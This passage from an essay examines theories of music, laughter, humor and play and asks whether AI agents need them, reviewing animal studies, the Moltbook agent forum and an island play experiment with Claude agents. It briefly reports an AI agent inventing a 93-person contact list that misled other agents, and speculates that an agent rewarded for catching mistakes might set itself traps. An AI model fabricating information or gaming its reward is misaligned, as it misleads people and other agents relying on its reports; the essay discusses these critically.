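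Other critics question the details. In a 2021 commentary on Mehr and colleagues' article, the psychologist Marcel Zentner notes that animals' territorial calls are often harsh, whereas music rarely makes people feel fear or anger. Killin, Brusse and colleagues observe in *Not by signalling alone* (2021) that individuals have to do the work of learning to sing, though the group does the signaling. Lumaca, Brattico and Baggio say the theory lacks a model of how the signaling works.

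The journal published 60 commentaries on the two theories. Savage and colleagues conclude that the commentators generally favor theirs, but two members of their team scored the commentaries. Savage and colleagues regard the theories as complementary, and they may be right, since singing could create a bond that the group displays to outsiders the next time it performs.

### Does moving in time make people cooperate?

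The two sides differ most clearly on whether making music together creates goodwill or only reveals it. Psychologists have tested this by having people move in synchrony, usually without music. In a well-known experiment by Wiltermuth and Heath, groups of three walked around a campus with an experimenter for seven minutes. Compared with participants who walked normally, those told to walk in step later felt more connected to the others and trusted them more, but were no happier.

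Atwood, Schachner and Mehr (2022), in *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research*, suspect that people merely report what they expect to feel. They described the walk to 216 people who had not taken it and asked how the walkers would feel. The answers matched the original results, down to the lack of any difference in happiness. (Schachner is also one of Savage's colleagues, so the dispute doesn't divide neatly into camps.)

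The experimenters may have influenced the results as well. In about 75 percent of published studies, they knew which participants had moved in time. Rennung and Göritz analyzed many studies together and found that in the nine experiments where the experimenter didn't know, synchrony had no detectable effect on behavior, though it still improved participants' attitudes toward each other. Schachner and a colleague repeated one of Wiltermuth and Heath's tests twice with experimenters who didn't know, and found no increase in cooperation or trust.

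Tunçgenç, Bamford and colleagues (2023), in *The Synchrony-Prosociality Link Cannot Be Explained Away as Expectancy Effect*, reply with studies of infants, who are unlikely to guess what a psychologist hopes to find. In one, 14-month-olds who had bounced in time with an adult were more helpful afterward, although a different experimenter was present for the helping test. In another, 12-month-olds preferred partners that had moved in time with them, while 9-month-olds did not. Adults in a virtual-reality experiment felt closer to animated figures that moved in time with them, and neither the adults nor the experimenters had been told who was in which condition. But the adults could presumably see whether the figures kept time with them, so they may still have had expectations.

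These results suggest that moving in time with each other makes people feel somewhat closer. The evidence that it makes adults more helpful or cooperative is much weaker.

Romero-Naranjo (2026) suggests in *Beyond unison* that researchers have been testing the wrong kind of music. When everybody taps the same beat, nobody can tell who made a mistake, but when each player has a separate part, the others can hear who keeps going after a neighbor falters, and may prefer that person as a partner in other work. People would then learn from music whom to trust, without feeling closer to everyone. The idea is largely untested, though it fits another finding about the 14-month-olds, who were more helpful to a second adult only if they had seen that she was friendly with the adult they had bounced with.

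### Would copies need to bond?

Two copies of the same trained network have the same dispositions, and if they work for the same owner, they also have much the same interests. Mehr and colleagues note that signals between parties with identical interests, such as the cells of a body, evolve to be as efficient as possible. By that reasoning, such copies would do better to send each other short messages than to sing.

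Copies of the same model can still have reason to distrust each other. Suppose one company uses a copy to buy steel and another uses a copy to sell it. The seller may have instructions to hide a defect, and the buyer can't learn this by examining its own character. A contract with a deposit, like the one for audits, would protect the buyer better than music would.

Contracts cover only what people foresee and can check. A supplier who likes a customer may warn of a shortage that their contract doesn't mention. Agents that deal with each other for years on behalf of different owners might need that kind of goodwill, though they might also build it by keeping a record of past favors. A song could have a lasting effect on an agent only if the agent remembered it, and many systems keep nothing from one session to the next unless somebody stores it.

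The theory that music advertises a coalition applies even less well to copies of one agent. A thousand copies could sing in perfect time on the day they were installed, so their performance would not show that they had ever worked together. Nor would singing to a child prove that the agent was paying attention to the child, because a company can run one copy that sings and another that answers email. Romero-Naranjo's proposal fits agents of different designs better, since some would be more reliable than others. But a log of which tasks each agent finished on time would also show which ones were reliable.

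### What a language model inherits

The by-product theory fits language models better. A model trained on human writing learns to write lyrics and stories along with other kinds of text. This ability will probably persist as long as developers want models with a broad command of language. It takes extra computing only when used, so training could stop an agent from writing verse at work without removing the ability.

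Later models might lose the ability too if developers trained them only on office records or on computer-generated sequences like those in Cowsik and colleagues' experiment. As with jokes, a model can learn people's songs without gaining their pleasure in singing, which Pinker thinks led people to invent music.

### What groups of agents make together

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) found that populations of language models settled on shared conventions with nobody in charge. Some populations came to strongly favor certain conventions even though individual agents had no such bias, and a committed minority could impose a different convention on the rest. Such conventions are a start, though they are far simpler than a ritual or an in-joke.

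Moltbook, a forum for AI agents modeled on Reddit, is a much larger and messier case. It opened in January 2026, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents, which post, comment and vote in sections called "submolts". One early post, listed in *Autoreflection* (2026), is titled "TIL: AI Social Media Is Emotionally Exhausting and I Love It". "TIL" is Reddit slang for "today I learned", so at least the form of the title comes from people.

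Researchers disagree about what the agents are doing. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports many of the statistical patterns of human communities among the agents. But agents that learned from human forums might reproduce those patterns without getting anything from each other. According to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), short chains of contacts connect the agents, as in human networks, but their activity may be a thin imitation of social media without sustained exchange. The paper leaves open the possibility that agents are social in ways that look very different from human conversation. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) calls the gap between the agents' social output and its substance an "illusion of sociality".

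It is also unclear how much of the forum people wrote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes it as having no human users in the loop, but *Agents in the Wild* explains that people can take part through their AI assistants, so they can presumably tell the assistants what to post. Press reports cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) called the site "AI theater" and attributed posts about an AI takeover to human trolls. A striking post is therefore weak evidence of agent culture unless researchers also have the instructions the agent was given.

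### Telling imitation from a working convention

Researchers could start with twenty separate groups of agents, all copies of one model, and give each group shared work for several weeks. No people would take part, and the researchers would log every instruction. Suppose the agents began opening their messages with a line of verse. If all twenty groups used similar lines, the habit would probably come from the model's training, although Ashery and colleagues' results suggest that a population can develop a preference of its own. If the lines differed from group to group, each group would have come up with its own, but the habit might still be useless.

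To find out, the researchers could replace the verse in half the groups with a neutral phrase of the same length. If those groups worked just as well, the verse was probably decoration. They should also test for uses that ordinary work doesn't reveal. Savage and colleagues point out that people who know the same songs probably learned them in the same community, which makes a song something like a password. The researchers could add a copy of the model that was new to the group and see whether the others noticed that it didn't know the verse.

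They could then penalize the agents for every word, copy the most successful groups with small variations, and repeat this many times. Mere decoration should gradually disappear. If the verse shrank to a four-digit code that still kept impostors out, the verse would have had a function, but one that didn't require poetry.

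## Humor and laughter, and what a machine might need of them

Babies laugh when tickled long before they understand jokes. Laughter is a sound, while humor is the ability to find things funny and to amuse others. Many animals make sounds like laughter, but only people are known to tell jokes, so laughter and humor may need separate explanations.

### Laughter is older than jokes

In 2009 the psychologist Marina Davila-Ross and her colleagues published an analysis of the sounds that apes make when tickled. According to the magazine Discover, they recorded seven orangutans, five gorillas, four chimpanzees, five bonobos and three human babies. *Laughter, play faces and mimicry in animals* reports that the family tree they drew from the sounds alone had the same shape as the one geneticists draw from DNA. That match would be unlikely if each species had evolved its sound separately.

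De Gregorio, Davila-Ross and Lameira (2026), in *Rhythm and timing in laughter*, analysed 140 bouts of laughter from 13 young apes and four children. They divided each interval between bursts of sound by the sum of that interval and the next, which gives 0.5 if the bursts are evenly spaced. The ratios clustered around 0.5 when apes and children were tickled, but not when they wrestled, perhaps because being squeezed and hit makes it impossible to breathe regularly. Children also laughed faster when tickled than when playing, but apes did not. The researchers conclude that apes have laughed in an evenly timed way for at least 15 million years. But the study included only two gorillas, and most of its recordings of apes being tickled came from the earlier research, so it does not independently check the earlier result.

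When people tickle rats, the rats chirp at about 50 kilohertz, which is too high for us to hear. The neuroscientists Jaak Panksepp and Jeffrey Burgdorf introduced the tickling technique in 2000. It imitates a play fight, in which a hand touches the back of the rat's neck and then pins the rat. Hinchcliffe, Mendl and Robinson (2020), in *Rat 50 kHz calls reflect graded tickling-induced positive emotion*, tested whether the chirps show pleasure. Sixteen male rats learned to dig for food in two materials, one of which they were always given just after being tickled. When later offered both, the rats on average preferred that material, and those that had chirped more during tickling tended to prefer it more strongly (a correlation of 0.89).

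Hinchcliffe and colleagues don't conclude that rats laugh. Laughter and smiling don't reliably show whether a person enjoys being tickled, so the rats' chirps are a better guide to pleasure than our laughter is. Rats also keep their mouths closed when tickled, while apes and people usually open theirs, which suggests that chirping and laughter have separate origins.

Separate origins also mean that selection has favored such sounds more than once. Winkler and Bryant (2021), in *Play vocalizations and human laughter*, reviewed reports of sounds that animals make during play and found them in at least 65 species, including cows, seals, mongooses and three kinds of bird, according to an article by Jessica Wolf of UCLA. Only 28 of the species had sounds that they used exclusively in play, according to Popular Science's *Laughter is a key part of play for many animals*.

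Play calls most likely serve to tell a playmate that an attack isn't serious. The thesis *The role of 50 kHz ultrasonic vocalizations as play signals in rats* tested this by preventing some animals from calling. Young rats went on playing peacefully without the calls. Among adults, which play more roughly, the calls seemed necessary in some situations to keep play from turning into a fight.

AI agents could need a signal that an attack is only practice. Suppose a company has one agent attack another's defenses as a drill. If the defender mistakes the drill for a real attack, it may shut down the company's systems. The attacker can't just say that it is practicing, because a real intruder would say the same, but it can show an authorization signed with the company's cryptographic key. The defender can check the signature without any sense of humor. Rats can't verify each other's calls this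 way, and the calls presumably work because both players usually want the game to go on.

### Teasing apes

Among nonhuman animals, apes are the best candidates for having something like humor. Laumer, Winkler and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous playful teasing in four great ape species*, searched 75 hours of video from two zoos and found 142 clear cases of teasing. An ape would offer an object and pull it back, poke a resting adult, or swing something in front of another's face. The teaser then often looked at the other's face for a response, and repeated or varied the trick if there was none. Human infants tease their parents in similar ways from about eight months, before they can talk.

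Teasing resembles joking in that the teaser has to anticipate what the other expects and then do something else. Laumer and colleagues infer that the mental abilities behind joking are at least 13 million years old. But 84 of the 142 cases came from chimpanzees, and one juvenile did all the teasing among the gorillas, while another did all of it among the orangutans. The video also can't show whether the apes found it funny, and they rarely made the faces that usually accompany play.

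Even in people, laughter from tickling differs from laughter at a joke. Kamiloğlu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Tickling induces a unique type of spontaneous laughter*, collected 887 spontaneous laughs. Both a computer and human listeners could tell laughs caused by tickling from those caused by jokes, funny videos or other people's misfortunes. People may therefore have kept an old play signal and added a newer use for it.

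### Rules broken harmlessly

McGraw and Warren (2010), in *Benign violations*, explain why it is funny when a company that makes pork sausages hires a rabbi as its spokesman. The rabbi breaks a rule, since Jewish law forbids pork, but nobody gets hurt, and many readers don't follow the rule themselves. On their theory, people are amused when something seems wrong and all right at the same time. Tickling fits too, because it is an attack by someone who means no harm. Older theories, in which we laugh at whatever is incongruous, wrongly predict that accidentally killing a loved one would be funny.

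McGraw and Warren asked 66 people to read the story of the rabbi and three others like it, along with harmless versions of each. The rabbi story made 62 percent of them laugh, and the version with a farmer in the same job made 12 percent laugh. Across all four stories, the figures were 44 percent for the originals and 5 percent for the harmless versions. Only 21 percent thought hiring the rabbi was wrong, and half of all the participants laughed but didn't think hiring him was wrong. McGraw and Warren can reply that these people noticed a broken rule but didn't care about it. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any joke breaks some rule or expectation.

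In the second experiment, people read about a man who either buried his father's ashes or snorted them, while an observer noted who smiled or laughed. They could say that the act was both wrong and not wrong. Of those who saw it both ways, 44 percent smiled or laughed, compared with 13 percent of the rest. Some of that gap arises because many of the rest had read about an ordinary burial.

Two further tests avoid this problem. An offensive act amused 61 percent of students when it did no harm and 28 percent when it did. A church's raffle of a large SUV amused 92 percent of students who never went to church and 62 percent of churchgoers. The samples were small, with 36 and 39 people, but both results are what the theory predicts.

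A machine that monitors other agents also has to separate harmless breaches from harmful ones. It can do this by estimating how unusual an act is and how much damage it could do, and it needs no feeling to combine the two estimates.

### Catching a mistaken assumption

"I wondered why the Frisbee was getting bigger, and then it hit me." Because the speaker was wondering about something, the listener takes "it hit me" to mean that the answer occurred to him, then realizes that the Frisbee hit the speaker. The joke depends on a false belief that the listener never consciously adopted.

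Matthew Hurley, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Reginald Adams built a theory on such cases in their book *Inside Jokes* (2011). They argue that the mind constantly fills gaps with guesses because it has no time to check everything, and that some of the guesses are wrong. Finding and removing the wrong ones takes effort, so evolution made it pleasant. Bownds (2011), in *why we laugh*, summarizes the conditions for amusement: the false belief has to be active, it has to have slipped in unnoticed, and it has to be harmless at the moment of discovery. A driver who realizes that the brakes aren't working has also caught a mistaken assumption, but is too frightened to be amused.

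The main support for Hurley, Dennett and Adams's theory is that it fits more than a hundred examples, including musical jokes and dark humor. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, since the three chose the examples and explained them afterward. Kaufman notes in *Does Evolution Have A Sense of Humor?* that the theory is hard to refute, partly because the three accept that people may long ago have started using humor for other purposes.

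Of humor's proposed functions, rewarding the discovery of wrong assumptions matters most for AI systems, which also fill gaps with guesses. But an AI agent can calculate when to check its assumptions. Suppose hidden wrong assumptions spoil 5 percent of its tasks, each spoiled task loses 100 units, and a check uses 2 units and catches half of the errors. Checking saves an average of 2.5 units per task, more than the 2 it uses. If only 3 percent of tasks were spoiled, checking would save 1.5 units, and the agent should skip it. Amusement can't make that distinction, and it rewards only the discovery of harmless errors, while the agent most needs to find the harmful ones.

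A reward for catching one's own mistakes also has the drawback of making mistakes attractive. People pay comedians to plant false beliefs in them so that they can enjoy discovering them. An agent with such a reward might likewise set itself traps instead of checking its work, much as the coin flipper in the earlier example kept collecting its reward for surprise. An engineer who used something like amusement in training would have to guard against this. The reward might still help a learner that can't estimate how often it is wrong, for the same reason a taste for novelty helped the simulated bird.

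### Showing off a quick mind

A student asked to caption a cartoon of a snowman on a psychiatrist's couch might write, "Whenever I warm to someone, I lose part of myself." Such a caption is hard to write because it has to be true of patients in one sense and of snowmen in another. Miller's theory treats jokes, like art, as displays of mental quality.

Greengross and Miller (2011), in *Humor ability reveals intelligence, predicts mating success, and is higher in males*, gave 400 students two intelligence tests and three cartoons to caption, and had judges rate how funny the captions were. The more intelligent students wrote funnier captions, and the funnier students reported more success with sexual partners. But an earlier study, Greengross (2009), found that professional comedians were funnier than students, with no link between intelligence and humor among the comedians. Perhaps nearly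 all the comedians were intelligent enough, and practice made the remaining difference. Driebe (2021) notes that such studies measured humor in writing, whereas people usually judge a possible partner's humor in conversation.

As with poems, a client would learn more about an AI agent by testing it on the work it would be hired to do than by asking it for a caption.

### Finding out what somebody knows

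"A man walks into a bar. Ouch." The joke works only on people who know that jokes often begin with a man entering a bar for a drink. *The Hurley Model of Humor* points out that telling listeners beforehand that the man walks into a metal bar ruins the joke. The anthropologists Thomas Flamson and Clark Barrett see this dependence on what listeners know as the point of humor. They compare a joke to an encrypted message that only people with the right background knowledge can decode, so a laugh identifies someone who shares that knowledge.

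Suppose that one stranger in ten shares your background, that 80 percent of those who share it laugh at a certain joke, and that 20 percent of the others laugh out of politeness. One laugh then raises the chance that a stranger shares your background from 10 to 31 percent. A laugh at a second joke of the same kind raises it to 64 percent, and a laugh at a third raises it to 88 percent. The theory predicts that people prefer the company of those who laugh at obscure jokes over those who laugh at jokes everybody gets. The theory of mistaken assumptions doesn't predict this, so an experiment could test one theory against the other.

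Agents from different companies may also want to find out whether the other side knows something without revealing it. For an exact secret, one agent can send a random number, and the other can reply with a scrambled code calculated from the number and the secret. Only an agent that already knows the secret can check the reply. This doesn't work for vaguer knowledge, such as how things are done in a hospital. To test for that, an agent might make an ambiguous request and see how the other interprets it. This is close to telling a joke, except that the other agent only has to answer, not laugh.

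### Laughing together

Five strangers are stuck in an elevator, and one asks whether the others come here often. Everybody laughs, though the joke is old. In *Laughter and its role in the evolution of human social bonding*, Dunbar explains laughter by its effect on the group, so the quality of the joke matters little.

People laugh while breathing out and, unlike other apes, don't breathe in between bursts. This empties the lungs and strains the chest muscles, and Dunbar thinks the strain releases endorphins, the body's own painkillers, which make people feel closer to each other. In experiments published in 2012, he and his colleagues found that people could stand more pain after laughing together at comedy than after watching something that wasn't funny. People are also up to 30 times as likely to laugh at a comedy video in a group as alone. This shows that laughter is social, but not that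 it creates bonds, since people may laugh more readily with those they already like.

Laughter of this kind is largely involuntary, which is partly why people trust it. A machine can produce a laugh whenever that is useful, so one agent would learn little from another's laughter. But an agent that makes a person laugh may well strengthen that person's attachment to it, whether or not the agent is amused.

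### How good are language models at jokes?

In 2023 language models were clearly worse than people at understanding jokes. Hessel, Marasović and colleagues tested them on the *New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2023). The best models that were shown the cartoons were 30 percentage points less accurate than people at matching captions to them. GPT-4 explained why captions were funny better than the other models did, but in more than two-thirds of comparisons people preferred an explanation written by a person.

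Two years later, Wu, Weber and Müller compared memes made by people, by people with a language model's help, and by a model alone, in *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (2025). On average, raters found the memes made by the model alone the funniest, most creative and most worth sharing. But the funniest individual memes came from people working without the model. *Pun Unintended*, a 2025 paper by Zangari and colleagues, suggests that models can recognize the form of a joke without understanding it, since small changes to a pun were enough to mislead them. "A man walks into a pub. Ouch" is this kind of change, because it looks like the earlier joke but no longer has a double meaning. Newer models have replaced the ones in all these tests, so the results describe past performance rather than a limit.

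Because people rate, share and pay for these jokes, developers have a reason to keep the skill even if it doesn't help models detect errors or avert fights. Like the spaniel's floppy ears, it could last without doing anything for the model, though perhaps not in agents that deal only with other software.

### Would other minds have a sense of humor?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI systems with goals different from ours would share our sense of humor, because humor played such a particular role in human prehistory. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they add that losing it would be tragic in itself. But they don't expect such systems to be cold logicians, and think an AI might have strange priorities, including a "distant analogue" of a sense of humor that would make no sense to us.

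Their argument is weak for laughter as a play signal. Birds and mammals seem to have evolved play sounds independently, so the function of these sounds can't depend on accidents of human history. It does depend on having something to lose in a mock attack, such as a body that a playmate could injure. The argument is stronger for jokes, since no other species is known to tell them and the closest parallels come from our nearest relatives.

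If Hurley, Dennett and Adams are right, the problem humor solves is also general, because any mind that guesses to save time will sometimes guess wrong without noticing. Only the solution, a burst of pleasure, would be specific to humans. Researchers could look for an analogue by offering an agent two equally useful puzzles, one of which leads the solver into a false assumption and then exposes it. An agent that kept choosing the misleading puzzle, even when it used more computing, would have a taste for something like a punch line. The puzzles would have to suit the agent, and a person might not see what was funny about them.

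## Do AI agents already play?

Choosing a harder puzzle when an easier one would do just as well is close to what the philosopher Bernard Suits meant by playing a game. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined it as voluntarily accepting unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but agrees to hit it there with a club because that rule makes the game possible.

The word "voluntarily" excludes most of what machines do with games. AlphaZero can't refuse the rules of chess, because its program lets it choose only legal moves. About 700 AI agents play SpaceMolt, an online space game without human players. But they joined because people signed up and told them to, according to Gizmodo's *Players of an MMORPG for AI Agents Spontaneously Generated Their Own Religion*.

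Suits defined games, not play in general. A kitten that pounces on a leaf is playing but follows no rules, while a professional golfer who has come to hate golf still accepts its obstacles for the money. So a machine might play games, or do things for their own sake, without doing both.

It is hard to say what "for its own sake" means for a language-model agent. A kitten's brain rewards it as it pounces, but an agent usually receives rewards only in training. Once a company deploys it, its network normally stops changing and it receives no rewards. In that sense it never acts for a reward, whether it is playing chess or processing invoices, so the lack of reward can't show that it is playing.

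It is more useful to ask whether an activity serves a further goal. Researchers can look for one in the agent's plans or offer the agent a shortcut. An agent climbing a hill should accept a lift to the top if it only wants to be there, and decline if it is playing. Neither answer would show whether the agent enjoys climbing, or feels anything at all.

### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, released in October before peer review, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a simulated island to play on and no task. Thirteen agents, all named Eko, each spent 30 hours there alone. Each was a copy of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.7, running inside the coding assistant Claude Code, and controlled a body that could walk, jump, and pick up, place and throw things. The island had hills of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and its highest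 point was a pillar called the Spire. The agents perceived the island only through text listing the position and shape of every object.

The first message to each agent was "Begin". Whenever an agent stopped, an automatic reply told it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour the researchers started a new conversation and put all the objects back where they had been. The agents kept only their own files, including their notes.

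The agents all started out the same but spent their time very differently. They built towers, bowled with the rock, threw cubes at the ring and laid out constellations on the ground. Eight of them reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in its second hour and the latest in its thirtieth. Some also rested, answering each automatic message with a single full stop.

Cloos and colleagues report four signatures of play, based on Burghardt, Suits and other writers on the subject.

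The agents made up rules they didn't need. One surrounded a monument with eight cubes and set out to hop from cube to cube around it without touching the ground. It could have walked, so this fits Suits's definition well.

They also repeated activities with variations. One agent drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, checking a list of its earlier figures each time to find a new subject.

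The agents used objects to represent other things. One arranged the twelve cubes as a clock face and, when it was four in the afternoon in the real world, stood at four o'clock as the hour hand. Another accidentally threw the ring into the ocean, then built a heart as a memorial to it.

Finally, the agents seemed to pursue goals for their own sake. One agent wrote a program to juggle two blocks, and the program reported 50 successful rounds in 2.4 seconds. A block took about 2.6 seconds to go up and down once, so the agent concluded that it had been grabbing most of the blocks before they were out of reach. It canceled its record and tried again under stricter rules. This suggests that it wanted more than the record, but an assistant trained to check its work might have corrected the mistake even if it didn't care about juggling.

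One agent came close to making a joke. According to ČT24, a Czech news channel, the agent's tall tower collapsed, and instead of trying again it made a piece out of three cubes and called it "Hubris".

### What the agents learned

The researchers then gave the agents four goals, with an hour for each on a fresh copy of the island. They compared these agents with 13 otherwise identical ones whose notes were blank.

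| Goal | Agents with 30 hours on the island | Agents with no experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build more than two towers of five cubes | 8 of 13 succeeded | 2 of 13 succeeded |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest possible tower | About the same | About the same |

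Twelve cubes make only two five-cube towers. To build more, an agent had to know that throwing the rock hard enough produces new cubes, which the researchers had left for the agents to discover. The best experienced agent built 16 towers, and the best inexperienced one built 6.

Both groups used the same network, so the difference had to come from the notes. To confirm this, Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of the rock trick from one agent's files. The agent then built two towers on average instead of six, but did as well as before on the other three goals.

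Another agent had learned to throw a block while jumping, which sends the block much higher. Without its notes on this technique, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to get a block onto the Spire. But when the goal was to put more objects there, it did better without the notes, apparently because it went back to placing objects by hand, which is slower but more reliable.

Six of the agents discovered the jumping throw. The researchers had not known that the simulator allowed it, because the language model GPT-5.5 had written the simulator's code and added the rule without being told to.

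The notes also contained mistakes. One agent had written that it could not stack cubes reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers once the researchers erased this belief. Another noted as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and told itself not to waste time on it. It never stood on a raised platform in its 30 hours or in the tests, and spent most of its time drawing. This was the agent that made a new figure every hour, and its false belief may have contributed to that. Two of the experienced agents built nothing higher than four cubes, which was worse than any beginner did.

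The tests show that the agents learned something, but not that they needed to play to learn it, because the inexperienced agents had spent no time on the island before the test. A fairer comparison would include agents that had spent 30 hours on assigned exercises or on surveying the island for somebody else. Those agents would also have taken notes. One inexperienced agent worked out the rock trick during its one-hour test, which suggests that an agent can sometimes learn as much by doing the job.

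The tests also took place on the same island, so the agents could use their notes on its hills and objects. The theory that play is training for the unexpected predicts that they would also do better on an island they had never seen, but these tests don't show whether that's true.

Nathan Cloos, who led the project, told ČT24 that the improvement is causal evidence that this play shares some basic mechanisms with human and animal play. Erasing the notes gave good causal evidence for a narrower claim, that the notes helped. Biologists still disagree about whether play improves animals' skills, and nobody thinks it does so through written notes.

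Cloos also said that the agents learn far more efficiently than systems trained by reward, because they needed 30 hours of experience instead of thousands of years. But the language model had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

### Was it only following a script?

The researchers did not ask the agents to play, but they did describe Eko's character. A starting file told each agent that it was "naturally curious", got bored easily and loved exploring, and that humor was allowed. UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks* concludes that the experiment's setup largely prompted the humanlike behavior. An assistant that has learned to follow instructions might treat such a description as a task.

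Cloos and colleagues tested this by running five more agents without the file and with much shorter instructions. They found no clear difference in the range of activities. They counted activities rather than rating how playful they were, and the agents still received the automatic messages and a file that told them how to record what they learned. Even so, the description of Eko's character was apparently not what made the agents build, draw and throw things.

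The description wasn't enough by itself, either. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the same file but did much less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded laying out a pattern. The difference probably comes from how the companies trained the models, although the agents also ran inside different coding assistants.

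The hourly restarts may matter more than the file. Agents that ran for several hours without a restart became less active and often got stuck doing nothing. A kitten also tires of playing with a leaf, but it starts again on its own after a nap.

Another problem is that language models rated the play. Claude Opus 5 scored episodes of behavior on the four signatures, and gave Opus 4.7 about five times the total that it gave Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company. The researchers sensibly removed the models' names and told the judge to count only what the agents did, not what they said about it. But the totals add up all the episodes, so an agent can score higher by being busier as well as by being more playful.

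The scale for the fourth signature is also doubtful. Someone who starts a tower, turns it into a bridge and then keeps extending it gets full marks. The scale measures how freely an agent changes its goals, so a merely distracted agent might score well. People could rate a sample of the same episodes, preferably without reading the agents' comments.

The last worry is that the agents are only imitating people. Basketball, bowling, hearts and Orion all come from human culture, and the model has presumably read many stories about castaways. It might in effect be continuing such a story by doing what a curious castaway would do. Cloos and colleagues reply that the agents can't only be replaying examples from training, because the island was new and they learned things there that helped them later. That rules out rote copying, but the agents could still be acting, since an actor playing a castaway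 on a real island would also learn useful things about it.

Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that the behavior was striking but that she wanted more evidence about the thinking behind it. According to Infobae, she said that the models might really be playing, but that the paper doesn't have enough information to confirm it.

An agent that learned a game by imitation can still be playing, just as children who learn basketball by copying other people are. The test is whether the agent is inclined to play the game when nothing in its situation calls for a performance.

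### Agents with nothing to play with

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, left agents without a task or a world to act in. He ran six models from four companies three times each, for ten cycles per run. The agent's notes to itself at the end of one cycle started the next. The agents could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who answered only briefly. Their instructions said they had no external task and could do what they wanted, and ended with "Enjoy!"

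Most of them did nothing that looked like play. In all six of their runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used their freedom to pursue a project. One o3 agent saw the situation as a chance to build knowledge, became interested in how ants find routes, and designed an algorithm in which some scent trails repel instead of attract. It wrote a program to test the idea and checked the code for errors, but had no way to run it.

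In all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1, the agent turned to philosophy, mostly about its own nature. In four other runs, agents experimented on themselves. One of them, running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, incorrectly predicted its first action in the next cycle and called the result fascinating.

Designing an ant algorithm that nobody asked for may be as much an end in itself as stacking cubes, and people do such things as hobbies. But it looks more like work because it has the same form as the agent's work, a similarity that Burghardt's third criterion is meant to detect. The island agents had bodies and things to throw and climb, so perhaps agents need toys before anyone can recognize their play. The studies also used different models, with a newer Claude in the island study.

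Szeider thinks that training on human writing is the most plausible explanation for all three patterns. He also asked each model to rate, on a scale from 1 to 10, how much subjective experience each run involved. The same run could score anywhere from 1 to 9, depending on which model rated it. Ratings from language models are therefore a poor way to find out whether an agent feels anything.

### Three systems and five criteria

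Burghardt's criteria were designed for animals, but they can also distinguish three kinds of machine: a Go program that learns by self-play, an agent with an exploration bonus, and the agents on the island.

| Burghardt's criterion | Go program in self-play | Agent with an exploration bonus | Island agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not fully serve survival where it occurs | Met. A win in training defeats no rival. | Met. Opening an empty box brings no food. | Met. The hourly reset erases whatever they build. |
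| Spontaneous, willing, pleasurable or for its own sake | Not met. The program cannot choose another game or stop. | Arguable. The bonus works like a kitten's pleasure. | Arguable. They choose what to do, but a message keeps them going. |
| Differs from the serious version | Met. It moves faster and adds random noise. | Sometimes met, as when an agent opens boxes before they ever contain food. | Met. They throw and stack things before any task requires it. |
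| Repeated with variations | Met | Met until the bonus fades | Met |
| Begins when the animal is fed, safe and free of strong rival urges | Met only in the sense that it has no needs | Often not met. The simulated bird looked for novelty while it was hungry. | Met only in the sense that they have no needs |

Burghardt requires all five criteria, so self-play is not play by his definition. The agent with a novelty bonus is a closer case. The fact that engineers installed its reward shouldn't exclude it, since evolution installed the kitten's. It is more likely to fail the last criterion, because it seeks novelty whether or not its other needs are met.

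The island agents come closest to playing, and the case against them depends on how they understood the automatic messages. A coding assistant's serious behavior is work for a user. If an agent took the messages as requests from somebody who wanted to watch it explore, then exploring was its job and fails the first two criteria, however many games the agent invented. The transcripts give some evidence about this, but a model's account of its reasons may be incomplete. The shortcut test would help, as would telling an agent it could shut down whenever it liked and then leaving it alone.

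### Who would need to play?

Cloos and colleagues did not make the agents compete, so their results can't show whether play would survive competition. The researchers estimate that all their runs together used about $8,000 worth of computing. An owner whose agents competed for business would want to know whether the agents learned enough to justify that expense.

A few agents could play on behalf of many, because the agents stored what they learned in text files, which are easy to copy. Six of the 13 agents (46 percent) discovered the jumping throw. If that is the usual rate, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of five agents playing separately will find it. A million other agents could then read its notes without playing. This supports Branwen's argument better than his own catbot does, because these agents can share what they learn without retraining.

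Copying would also spread mistakes. In the AI Village, a project where agents from several companies work together and share a group chat, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. The other agents believed it and wasted more than eight hours. In a gaming contest in the same project, however, agents scored higher when they copied each other's choice of games. On the island, different agents held different false beliefs, so Cloos and colleagues suggest letting agents share their discoveries. If four agents' notes describe how to jump onto a hill and a fifth agent writes that it's impossible, a reader can guess which one is wrong. This is a reason to have several agents play, but not all of them.

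Owners may also have a reason to discourage play at work. Cloos and colleagues warn that an agent that sets its own goals may follow instructions less reliably, and that a factory robot should not improvise. They would instead give agents a kind of childhood, a period of play in a safe place before they start work. Play would then survive as preparation, but most working agents might never play themselves and only receive a copy of what another agent learned by playing.

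There has been little research on agents whose play uses up their own resources. AI Ludens' *Origin Story*, the web page of a small project, describes a survival game in which twelve agents had limited energy and could trade, talk, move or rest. In the first run, all twelve died after spending their time talking. Because none survived, the run can't show which agents selection would favor.

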